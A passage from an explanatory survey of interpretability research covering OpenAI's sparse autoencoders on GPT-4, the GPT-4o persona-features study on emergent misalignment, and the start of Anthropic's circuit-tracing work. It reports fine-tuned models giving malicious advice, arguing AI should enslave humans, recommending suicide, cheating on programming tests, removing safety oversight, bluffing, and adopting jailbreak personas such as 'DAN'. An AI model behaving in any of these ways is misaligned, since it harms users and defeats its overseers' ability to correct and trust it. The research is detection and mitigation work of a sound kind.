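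The second remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. During training, the program flags every feature that hasn't been active for 10 million tokens. It computes the main reconstruction's error, e = x − x̂, then uses the flagged features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, to build a reconstruction ê of that error. Training adds ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. The flagged features learn to represent what the active ones miss, until some are useful enough to reach the top k. This adds about 10% to the computation.

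With both remedies, 7% of the dictionary's 16 million features were dead by the same ten-million-token test that Anthropic used. About 15 million were live, compared with about 12 million in a Sonnet dictionary twice the size.

Gao and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders had a lower error than L1-penalised ones with the same number of active features, and that the gap grew with dictionary size. Dead features don't explain the difference, because the L1-penalised autoencoders, which on GPT-4 used Anthropic's latest published improvements, generally had no more of them than the TopK ones.

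### Where and how OpenAI recorded GPT-4

The team recorded the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. Anthropic had recorded Sonnet at the midpoint. The fraction alone isn't enough to work out the number of layers, but a later section examines whether the paper's settings together narrow down GPT-4's dimensions.

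Anthropic and OpenAI also prepared the activations differently. Anthropic multiplied all of Sonnet's activations by one constant, so tokens with longer vectors still counted for more in the error. OpenAI rescaled every vector to length 1, which gave each token equal weight. OpenAI's paper reports errors as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, so an error of 0.3 means that the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance.

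The researchers trained the largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, in contexts of 64 tokens each, or about two or three sentences. They concede that 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. The autoencoder could not have learned a feature that tracks a long argument or an instruction from several pages earlier.

### A series of models built like GPT-4

The study also covers a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup and increase in size up to GPT-4 itself. A colour scale in one plot shows the compute OpenAI used to pre-train each model, ranging from one millionth of GPT-4's amount to the full amount.

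*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an OpenAI study, used base models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. A footnote describing the experiment states that these models have the same general architecture and pre-training dataset as GPT-4, and that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are not among them. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had said only that the smaller models it used to predict GPT-4's loss were trained with the same methodology, which left open how closely they resembled GPT-4.

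GPT-4 is therefore one size of a design that OpenAI can build at very different scales. If GPT-4 uses an unusual kind of layer, its small relatives presumably use it too. But the ratio of two models' training compute doesn't determine the ratio of their sizes, because compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with a millionth of the compute would have a thousandth of the parameters if OpenAI reduced parameters and tokens by the same factor, or a millionth if it kept the number of tokens constant.

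The series allowed the autoencoder study to vary model size while keeping the design fixed. With k held at 32, autoencoders for larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as features were added.

Larger models may represent more concepts, and the researchers expected a broadly capable model to need a very large dictionary. But a larger model is normally also wider, and 32 numbers may capture less of a longer vector. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The pattern probably isn't specific to OpenAI's models. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, dictionaries of about 32,000 features with k = 32 explained 79.6% of the variance in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-1.7B and 74.3% in the larger Qwen3-8B.

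### The joint scaling law

For GPT-4, the team fitted one formula that predicts the error L from the number of features n and the number of active features k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second term doesn't contain n, so adding features can't reduce it. Researchers call this part of the error the irreducible loss.

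For k = 32, the natural logarithm of k is 3.466. Multiplying it by γ and adding β_n gives −0.163 as the power of n, and the remaining constants in the first term combine to a factor of 1.49. The second term comes to 0.20. The formula then reduces to:

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

| Features | Removable error | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁷ (131,072) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
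| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The paper writes only "log", but the plotted errors show that it means the natural logarithm. They lie roughly between 0.3 and 0.6, for dictionaries of about ten thousand to a hundred thousand features and values of k from 32 to 512. For 2¹⁷ features and k = 32, the fit gives 0.42 with natural logarithms, which is consistent with the plot, but 0.83 with base-10 logarithms, which is far above any plotted error.

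The 2²⁰ row and those below it lie beyond the plotted range. The law describes autoencoders trained until they stop improving. OpenAI's largest autoencoder has 16 million features, and OpenAI didn't have enough compute to train it that far. The value of 0.30 is therefore a prediction for a fully trained autoencoder of that size.

Because the exponent is small, reducing the error takes many more features and much more compute. Doubling the dictionary removes about 11% of the removable error, and halving that error takes about 71 times as many features. The number of training tokens also has to rise, roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4. Going from 2¹⁷ to 2²⁴ features, a 128-fold increase, takes about 23 times as many tokens and some 3,000 times the compute, and reduces the total error from 0.42 to 0.30. When OpenAI announced the study, it wrote that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take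 billions or trillions of features. Under the study's scaling law, even a trillion features would leave an error of 0.22 if only 32 could be active at once.

Raising k, the number of active features, reduces error more than adding features does. The law predicts an error of 0.27 for 131,072 features with k = 512, which is lower than its prediction for 16.8 million features with k = 32. But explanations become harder to find as k rises, and the law holds only while k is small compared with the model's width. Once k equals the width, the autoencoder can reproduce any vector exactly without finding any concepts.

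The researchers suggested reducing the compute needed by combining autoencoders with mixtures of experts, so that each activation would pass through only part of the dictionary. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tried this on GPT-2 small. The new design often matched TopK's error with about a tenth of the compute, although it did worse than TopK with the same number of features.

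### The error that more features can't remove

The irreducible term surprised the researchers because an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own direction and reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1, although such a dictionary would be useless. They added the term because it made the formula fit much better. They attribute it to activations mixing components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including pure noise. To test this, they trained autoencoders on random noise in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. The error fell only as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) on GPT-2 small's real activations, so the error from a noise component would look almost constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes.

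In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) propose curvature as an additional cause. If activations lie on a curved surface, a few straight directions can match it only approximately, and the mismatch grows with the curvature. They trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces, varying curvature and number of dimensions independently. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary, and almost none remained for perfectly flat surfaces.

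They also fitted OpenAI's law, without the irreducible term, to 844 public autoencoders covering every layer of two open-weight Gemma 2 models from Google. The exponent varied widely with depth. It was low in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through, within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that OpenAI's constants give for k = 50. OpenAI fitted its law at a single layer of GPT-4, at the same relative depth as this peak. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma 2 in this respect, its middle layers would need even larger dictionaries than the law suggests.

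The value of 0.20 is also less certain than it looks. Gao and colleagues fitted a second curve to GPT-4 autoencoders that they had trained to get the lowest error for a given amount of compute:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pre-training compute. With one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the predicted error is 0.24. With unlimited compute it would fall to 0.09, whereas under the joint law it would not fall below 0.16 for any k from 32 to 512. Both limits are extrapolations from autoencoders whose errors were well above them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding extrapolation in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* leaves 0.24 unexplained at k = 32. It seems safe to say that small sets of directions miss a good part of these activations at any practical dictionary size. The exact share is unknown, as is whether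 the missing part reflects something GPT-4 uses.

### What GPT-4 loses when it runs on the reconstruction

A low reconstruction error matters only if the autoencoder preserves the information the model uses. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from the 16-million-feature autoencoder. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute.

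The comparison needs a curve of loss against compute for GPT-4-like models, which the smaller models in the series can supply. The paper gives no absolute losses, but other studies allow a rough conversion. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reviews published scaling laws and finds that in nearly all of those without an irreducible term, loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. With a tenth of the compute, loss would then be about 12% higher.

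The same result looks far better on the scale that earlier studies used. That scale gives 100% to an autoencoder that leaves the loss unchanged and 0% to one that does as badly as replacing the activation with zeros:

fidelity = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

OpenAI's autoencoder scores 98.2%, a figure the paper gives only in a footnote. The problem is that a score of zero corresponds to setting the residual stream to zero, which erases the token itself and everything the model has computed about the text. The loss then becomes enormous, so almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison.

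Suppose GPT-4's normal loss were 2. A loss 12% higher would be 2.24, and a fidelity of 98.2% would then imply a loss of about 15.6 when zeros replace the activations. An autoencoder with a fidelity of 90% would raise the loss to about 3.4, the level of a model trained with roughly one thirty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. These losses are invented, but they show that a drop of a few percentage points in fidelity can mean a large increase in loss.

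The 10% figure applies only to one layer and one autoencoder that had not finished training. More training would probably improve the result. An earlier layer might also do better, because in GPT-2 small, substituting a reconstruction did more damage at later layers. Replacing the activations at several layers at once would presumably do more damage than replacing them at one.

### Which results are about GPT-4

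According to a footnote in the paper, each result either looked similar on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 or came from only one of them, so a plot with no model label may not cover GPT-4.

| Result | Model |
|---|---|
| 7% dead features among 16 million | GPT-4 |
| Joint scaling law with the constants above | GPT-4 |
| More features needed for larger models | GPT-4 series |
| Loss of a model with 10% of the compute | GPT-4 |
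| Single features that predict labels for texts | GPT-4 and GPT-2 small |
| Explanation of features by word patterns | GPT-2 small |
| Small effect on the output from removing one feature | GPT-2 small |
| Comparison of different layers | GPT-2 small |
| Steering to reduce profanity | GPT-2 small |
| Two subspaces in the residual stream | GPT-2 small |

The paper's most direct finding about a model's internal layout concerns a model other than GPT-4. The team sorted the features of one autoencoder by the directions they respond to and found two loosely separated groups. About a quarter of the features mostly used one quarter of the residual stream's dimensions, and the rest mostly used the other three quarters. Features in the smaller group each responded to fewer than a hundred different vocabulary entries, while some in the larger group responded to as many as a thousand.

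The description doesn't name the model, but the plot suggests it is GPT-2 small. The plot has one column for each dimension of the residual stream, and the axis ends somewhat past 600, which fits GPT-2 small's width of 768. It also shows about 30,000 features, a typical size for the paper's GPT-2 small autoencoders. The study doesn't show whether GPT-4's residual stream divides in the same way.

The test with labelled texts does cover GPT-4. The researchers used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive, whether a text is in Spanish, or whether the person it mentions is a journalist. For each task they found the feature whose strength best predicted the answer, then averaged the prediction loss over the tasks. Single values from GPT-4's residual stream, used instead of features, gave an average loss of 0.600, not much better than the 0.693 for guessing with even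 odds. The autoencoder features did better, and they kept improving during training even though the autoencoder never saw the labels. In the largest dictionary, the relevant features began to develop after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training.

As with Sonnet, the evidence that the information is present is stronger than the evidence that the features are the model's own units. In this case, that is because the researchers chose in advance which concepts to look for. They acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

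### How readable GPT-4's features are

The researchers found features in GPT-4 that respond to one concept in several languages, and others that respond to technical concepts such as rings in algebra. One feature that OpenAI chose for its announcement responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. It fires on passages about toddlers having bad days and software that "has warts", and on a religious text about human corruption. GPT-4 evidently represents some ideas that aren't tied to a particular word.

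Such examples usually come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. The researchers also looked at random activations, which were much less clear. Most features in GPT-2 small still seemed interpretable, but the researchers write that a large fraction of the random activations, "especially in GPT-4", don't yet correspond to a single concept. In the announcement, OpenAI adds that many features fire with no clear pattern, or fire on texts unrelated to their usual concept, and that it has no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid.

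The paper illustrates the danger with a feature from earlier OpenAI work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Explaining it as a feature for the word "stop" would give good recall, because the explanation covers every case in which the feature fires, but poor precision, because it also predicts activity on thousands of other uses of the word. The automatic scoring methods of the time gave far more weight to recall than to precision. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their features become more specific while the explanations stay broad.

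For GPT-2 small, the team measured both with a method that takes little compute and explains a feature as a list of short word patterns, with gaps allowed. They ran the model with feature strengths predicted from these patterns in place of the actual ones. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a table of which word tends to follow which, but the patterns left most of what the autoencoder had captured unexplained. More expressive explanations, tested by having GPT-4 predict a feature's activity, would have taken too much compute to check for precision even on this small model.

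Gao and colleagues think that better techniques, larger dictionaries and longer training could make GPT-4's features cleaner.

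## Persona features found by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

A year after building its dictionary for GPT-4, OpenAI trained the same kind of autoencoder on GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Unlike the earlier work, which was not meant to explain any particular behaviour, this was meant to find out why a little extra training could make the model malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. OpenAI released the paper in June 2025 and revised it in October, and it appeared at ICLR in 2026.

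### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code changed its answers on unrelated subjects. The model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this misalignment, which means behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. They called it emergent because language model researchers use that word for unexpected behaviours that appear only once a model is large or capable enough.

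*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment about it. Afterwards, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

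Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for example for a security lesson. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content. They could fine-tune GPT-4o and read its answers, but they worked outside OpenAI and could not look at its activations.

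Wang and colleagues first extended the effect to eight kinds of advice: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, they had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They then fine-tuned the August 2024 release of GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time. Each run took only about 94 steps, with 64 examples per step.

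The researchers measured misalignment by asking each model 44 questions and having GPT-4o grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice in any of the eight subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers in the training data caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

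### One dictionary for both versions

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, a method known as model diffing. The comparison requires describing both versions with the same set of features, so they trained one autoencoder on the base model, using part of GPT-4o's pre-training data, and applied it unchanged to the post-trained model and its fine-tuned copies. They chose the base model because they expected the features that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training.

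They used the TopK design from the GPT-4 study, with 64 active features per token and the same auxiliary loss against dead features. Other settings had changed:

| | GPT-4 autoencoder | GPT-4o autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 million | 2.1 million |
| Layer | five sixths of the way through | middle |
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 136 billion |
| Context length | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

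The dictionary is about an eighth of the size, but it was trained on more than three times as much text, in passages 16 times as long. The longer passages probably mattered, because many of the features the study found respond to the tone of a long passage rather than to particular words. An autoencoder that sees only two or three sentences at a time would have had less chance to learn them.

The published settings don't include the reconstruction error or the share of dead features, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of GPT-4o's middle layer the autoencoder captures. They do imply that GPT-4o's pre-training set had more than 136 billion tokens, because the autoencoder was trained on a single pass through that many tokens from only part of the set. The real total is surely far larger, and this minimum is of little use for estimating the model's size.

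### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 evaluation questions. They averaged each feature's strength over all tokens outside the system message (the developer's standing instructions), then subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models: the eight trained on obviously wrong advice and the one trained on insecure code. A feature's number in the paper is its rank, so it applies only to this dictionary.

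They kept the top 1,000 features, about one in 2,100, and tested each by steering the original GPT-4o. At every token, they replaced the activation a at the middle layer with:

a′ = a + s × m × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, m is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and s is the steering strength. The researchers began with s = 0.4 for every feature, which adds a vector 40% as long as a typical activation. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, meaning garbled or off-topic. This left the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

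Unlike Anthropic's steering of Sonnet, this method needs only the direction dᵢ, so it works regardless of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the rest of the activation. But the limit on incoherence is a modest safeguard, because it checks that answers are readable and on topic, not whether the model has lost knowledge. Anthropic had found that strong steering also made Sonnet lose much of its knowledge.

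The table's last column gives each feature's rank when the researchers repeated the comparison on the fine-tuning examples instead of the evaluation questions.

| Feature | What it responds to | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | 58 |
| #89, sarcastic advice | satirical bad advice | 73 |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | sarcasm in reported speech | 45 |
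| #55, sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic characters and comic banter | 47 |
| #340, "what not to do" | sarcastic opposites of common sense | 795 |
| #274, conflict in fiction | fan fiction | below 1,000 |
| #401, miscellaneous fiction | narration in mixed genres | 573 |
| #249, understatement | playing down something important | 322 |
| #269, scathing review | hostile reviews | 316 |
| #573, first-person narrative | reflective prose and dialogue | below 1,000 |

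Only one of the 30 features whose activation increased most, #10, is on the list. A large change in activation is evidently a poor guide to what drives the behaviour. Similarly, the most active features in Sonnet were mostly not needed to produce the answer "Sacramento".

### The toxic persona

Feature #10 had the strongest effect. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen joking in 1941 about the places they had attacked, or a villain in fan fiction. The published examples come from public text collections rather than GPT-4o's training data.

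In conversations with the post-trained model, the feature activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. It activates most strongly on those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. In a test on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones, a randomly chosen character-based jailbreak had a 96% chance of activating the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, and a 93% chance of activating it more strongly than a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind.

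Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the voice of a comically evil character. When prompted for one wish, the steered model responded with a wish for control over everyone's life and death. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. This is better evidence than the result of adding it, because the researchers had selected the feature for its effect when added, not when subtracted. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, reports that subtraction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but reduced it less completely in the one trained on bad legal information. It also calls steering a "blunt instrument", because answers sometimes became incoherent or stopped abruptly at strengths high enough to cause misalignment.

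The other features affect behaviour differently. On a broader set of 179 prompts, feature #10 led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while the satire feature, #31, did cause factual errors. Obviously wrong training data tended to activate the sarcasm features, and models trained on it gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong data tended to activate the understatement feature. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature, so the "toxic persona" feature explains at most part of GPT-4o's misbehaviour after fine-tuning.

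### Why wrong advice strengthens a persona

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Strengthening such a character makes wrong advice more probable, which the fine-tuning rewards. It also brings out the character's other habits, so the model becomes worse on unrelated subjects too.

They tested one step of this by steering the original model with #10, without fine-tuning, and measuring how well it predicted the training answers. Its loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on wrong advice can therefore reduce the loss by activating this direction. That doesn't explain why the model fails to learn a narrower lesson, such as being wrong only about cars. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports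 that the general solution, in which the model is misaligned across topics, has a lower loss and is more stable when perturbed.

Fine-tuning may not always use such a direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that whether it does in an open-weight model depends on the fine-tuning method. OpenAI's supervised experiments on GPT-4o all used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, so they don't show whether methods that train only a small add-on use such a direction.

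Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently. They gave GPT-4o and three other models a questionnaire about moral values while the models played various roles. Across the four model families, harmful fine-tuning made answers more all-or-nothing and less stable when repeated under one role. Their evidence on GPT-4o is only behavioural, since they could not see its activations. Both explanations could be partly right, because a model may favour a toxic character while also becoming worse at distinguishing characters in general.

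### Activation as a warning sign

Among the models fine-tuned on synthetic code and advice, the change in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For the strongest features, a single evaluation prompt was enough to classify a model accurately. The researchers had ranked the features using nine of the misaligned models, so this accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems.

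A better test mixed correct and wrong examples in a dataset of 6,000. The health mixtures used subtly wrong advice, which had played no part in the ranking. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. But feature #10 was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples (300) were wrong and the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues think this rise could give developers an early warning, though the sarcasm features were less useful for that purpose.

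The feature also became more active in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests by altering or skipping them. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more likely than a comparison model to remove safety oversight or to bluff about questions that needed tools it didn't have.

Some bad answers have another cause. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, including ordinary programming code, the model soon gave some misaligned answers and many garbled ones. Feature #10 was not very active in these models, and harmless and faulty datasets had similar effects. The researchers think this is probably a different phenomenon, and a monitor that tracked only feature #10 would miss it.

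### Reversing the change

The misalignment was easy to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code in batches of four, misalignment fell to about 0.1%. OpenAI's post gives the amount of training as 30 steps, or 120 examples. The paper also gives 120 examples but 35 steps, which would be 140 examples. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5% after 35 steps.

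The repair was less complete on other measures. Some kinds of misbehaviour in the broader test had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. In the model repaired with health advice, #10 became less active but stayed above its original level, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code. The result also comes from a single misaligned checkpoint and two repair datasets.

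This fast recovery suggests that GPT-4o's normal behaviour was still largely intact and that fine-tuning had mostly suppressed it. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, supports this interpretation. It uses the same autoencoder but examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after fine-tuning. Several of the features that best suppress misalignment respond to advice or to answers in question-and-answer text. Strengthening feature #-1, whose activation had fallen most, left both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model.

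In web text, feature #-1 activates on explanatory writing for consumers. In chats, it is the most active feature at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Weakening such features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, so they seem to protect against misalignment, but their absence alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause it.

### What the study discloses about GPT-4o's training

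The Sonnet study found a feature for dialogue and assistants, but could not show whether the assistant persona drew on something from pre-training. The GPT-4o study gives much better evidence because OpenAI trained its autoencoder only on the base model, so the features it found cannot be products of post-training. One feature that fires on consumer advice in web text is also the most active one where the finished model begins a reply. Another that fires on villains' speech is active when a user asks for an unrestricted character. At least these two features survived post-training with related meanings.

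Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a comparable structure in an open-weight model but extracted it from a version that had already been post-trained, so its origin is unclear. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar features in other open-weight models.

It is harder to tell how much else survived, because the paper gives no reconstruction error for the post-trained model. Anything that model represents along a new direction would be missing from the dictionary or spread over unrelated features. The paper also gives the autoencoder's location only as "the middle layer", without a number, and steering strengths only relative to the length of an activation, so readers can't work out GPT-4o's depth or width from them.

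OpenAI has disclosed more about the training of a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which it keeps for internal evaluations and customers never used, than about the version it deployed. To make the helpful-only model, OpenAI removed safety-related questions and refusals from the post-training data, then used a reward model (a network that scores answers) to train the model to answer every query. This implies that the ordinary post-training data contains such questions and refusals, but it doesn't show how many.

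The helpful-only model was slightly misaligned from the start, with a misalignment score of 7%. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about their lives. The researchers had not known of this behaviour and think it probably arose from the helpful-only training. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written datasets raised the score to as much as three times its original level, mostly because the model gave more of the same kinds of misaligned answers.

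When the team fine-tuned this model on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did. Safety training therefore neither causes emergent misalignment nor does much to prevent it in this setting. Betley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the cause by producing emergent misalignment in an open base model.

### Reinforcement learning on o3-mini

The researchers also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and receives a score for each. Another OpenAI model, o1, gave higher scores to insecure code or to inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. The researchers ran the same experiments on a helpful-only o3-mini, which OpenAI had post-trained without any safety data. Both versions had a misalignment score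 of 0% before this reinforcement learning.

Misalignment increased during most runs, although the ordinary o3-mini never learned to earn a high score for bad health advice and stayed aligned. Later versions were also less coherent, so the researchers reported the last one within their limits on incoherence. Safety training did make a difference here, as the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

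A score carries far less information than a written example of a bad answer, yet training with scores was enough to cause broad misalignment. To the researchers, this suggests that the model was drawing on something it already had. The chains of thought are consistent with this idea. The original o3-mini often referred to itself as ChatGPT, while models rewarded for bad answers sometimes took on other characters, including a "bad boy", an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" and "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak.

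These names are evidence only about o3-mini's written output, not its activations. The paper's autoencoder results all come from GPT-4o, so it is unknown whether o3-mini has a counterpart to feature #10.

### Finding causes without a second model

Model diffing requires a well-behaved version of the model for comparison, and it can miss a feature that causes a behaviour but didn't become much more active after fine-tuning. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses both problems by estimating each feature's effect on a particular answer.

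Ideally, they would reset a feature's direction to its average level and measure how much less probable the answer became. Doing that separately for two million features would take too much compute, so they use attribution, a first-order approximation of the kind Anthropic had applied to Sonnet. At token t, the estimated effect of feature i is:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

The vector aₜ is the activation at that token, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient gₜ is how the loss on the answer changes with small changes in aₜ. One backward pass through the later layers gives gₜ, and the same gₜ is used for every feature.

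If the activation extends 5 units further than average along a feature's direction, and each additional unit lowers the loss by 0.02, then δ is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Resetting the activation to its average along that direction should therefore raise the loss by about 0.1. If the loss is summed over the whole answer, this makes the answer about 10% less probable. The score is zero when the activation along a direction is at its average level, even if changing it would strongly affect the answer. It is also zero when a direction is very active but has no effect on the answer.

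The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the two levels. The formula also uses only the feature's direction and leaves out the autoencoder's encoder, so it can give a feature a high score on a token where that feature would not be among the 64 the autoencoder activates.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over each prompt's tokens, then compared good and bad answers from the same model to the same prompts. They had 35 such pairs from a model trained on wrong health information, and 148 from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, more features could change the behaviour through steering among the top 100 by attribution than among the top 100 by difference in activation, and their average effect was larger.

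The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", came first in both cases. It responds to long, emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory answers. It also had the strongest effect of any feature when used to steer an aligned model, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers don't explain why the same feature is involved in both flattering users and threatening them, which seem to have little in common.

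Their post doesn't name the model, but GPT-4o is a reasonable guess. The post says they typically use an autoencoder with two million features, which matches the GPT-4o dictionary, and the companion post on assistant features names GPT-4o's base model. If the guess is right, the result complicates the earlier study, because a feature outside its final ten would have outdone the toxic persona in at least one misaligned model. Alternatively, the "provocative" feature could be one of those ten under a new label, or could belong to a different dictionary.

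### An easy case

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward test of the method. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it occurred often, a model could grade it, and Betley and colleagues had supplied the questions that brought it out. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so most of GPT-4o's representations should have stayed the same and the misaligned ones should have been among the most obvious changes. A full post-training run changes far more, so for that the researchers suggest crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from the activations of two models at once.

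They also tried ranking features without the evaluation questions, which removes one of these advantages. Using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, they found the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features between ranks 45 and 73 (see the table above). An auditor could read 100 features by hand and would probably notice a group about villains and sarcasm. The auditor would still need a test for misbehaviour to confirm by steering that these features cause it.

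## Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku and what it shows of the model's structure

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each describe one layer, so they can't follow a computation from one layer to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing computations through the whole network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, mostly using a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024 and then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

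### A sparse copy of the MLP layers

Autoencoder features make it hard to trace computation because an MLP lies between one layer's features and the next. Each of the MLP's neurons responds nonlinearly to many features, so the effect of one feature depends on all the others. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using a large set of sparse features in place of the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already used transcoders to find circuits, the small parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour.

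Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec^(1→l) a¹ + W_dec^(2→l) a² + … + W_dec^(l→l) aˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ the list of feature strengths, and ŷˡ the estimate of the MLP's true output yˡ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training covers all layers together and minimises

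Σ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i‖ aᵢ)

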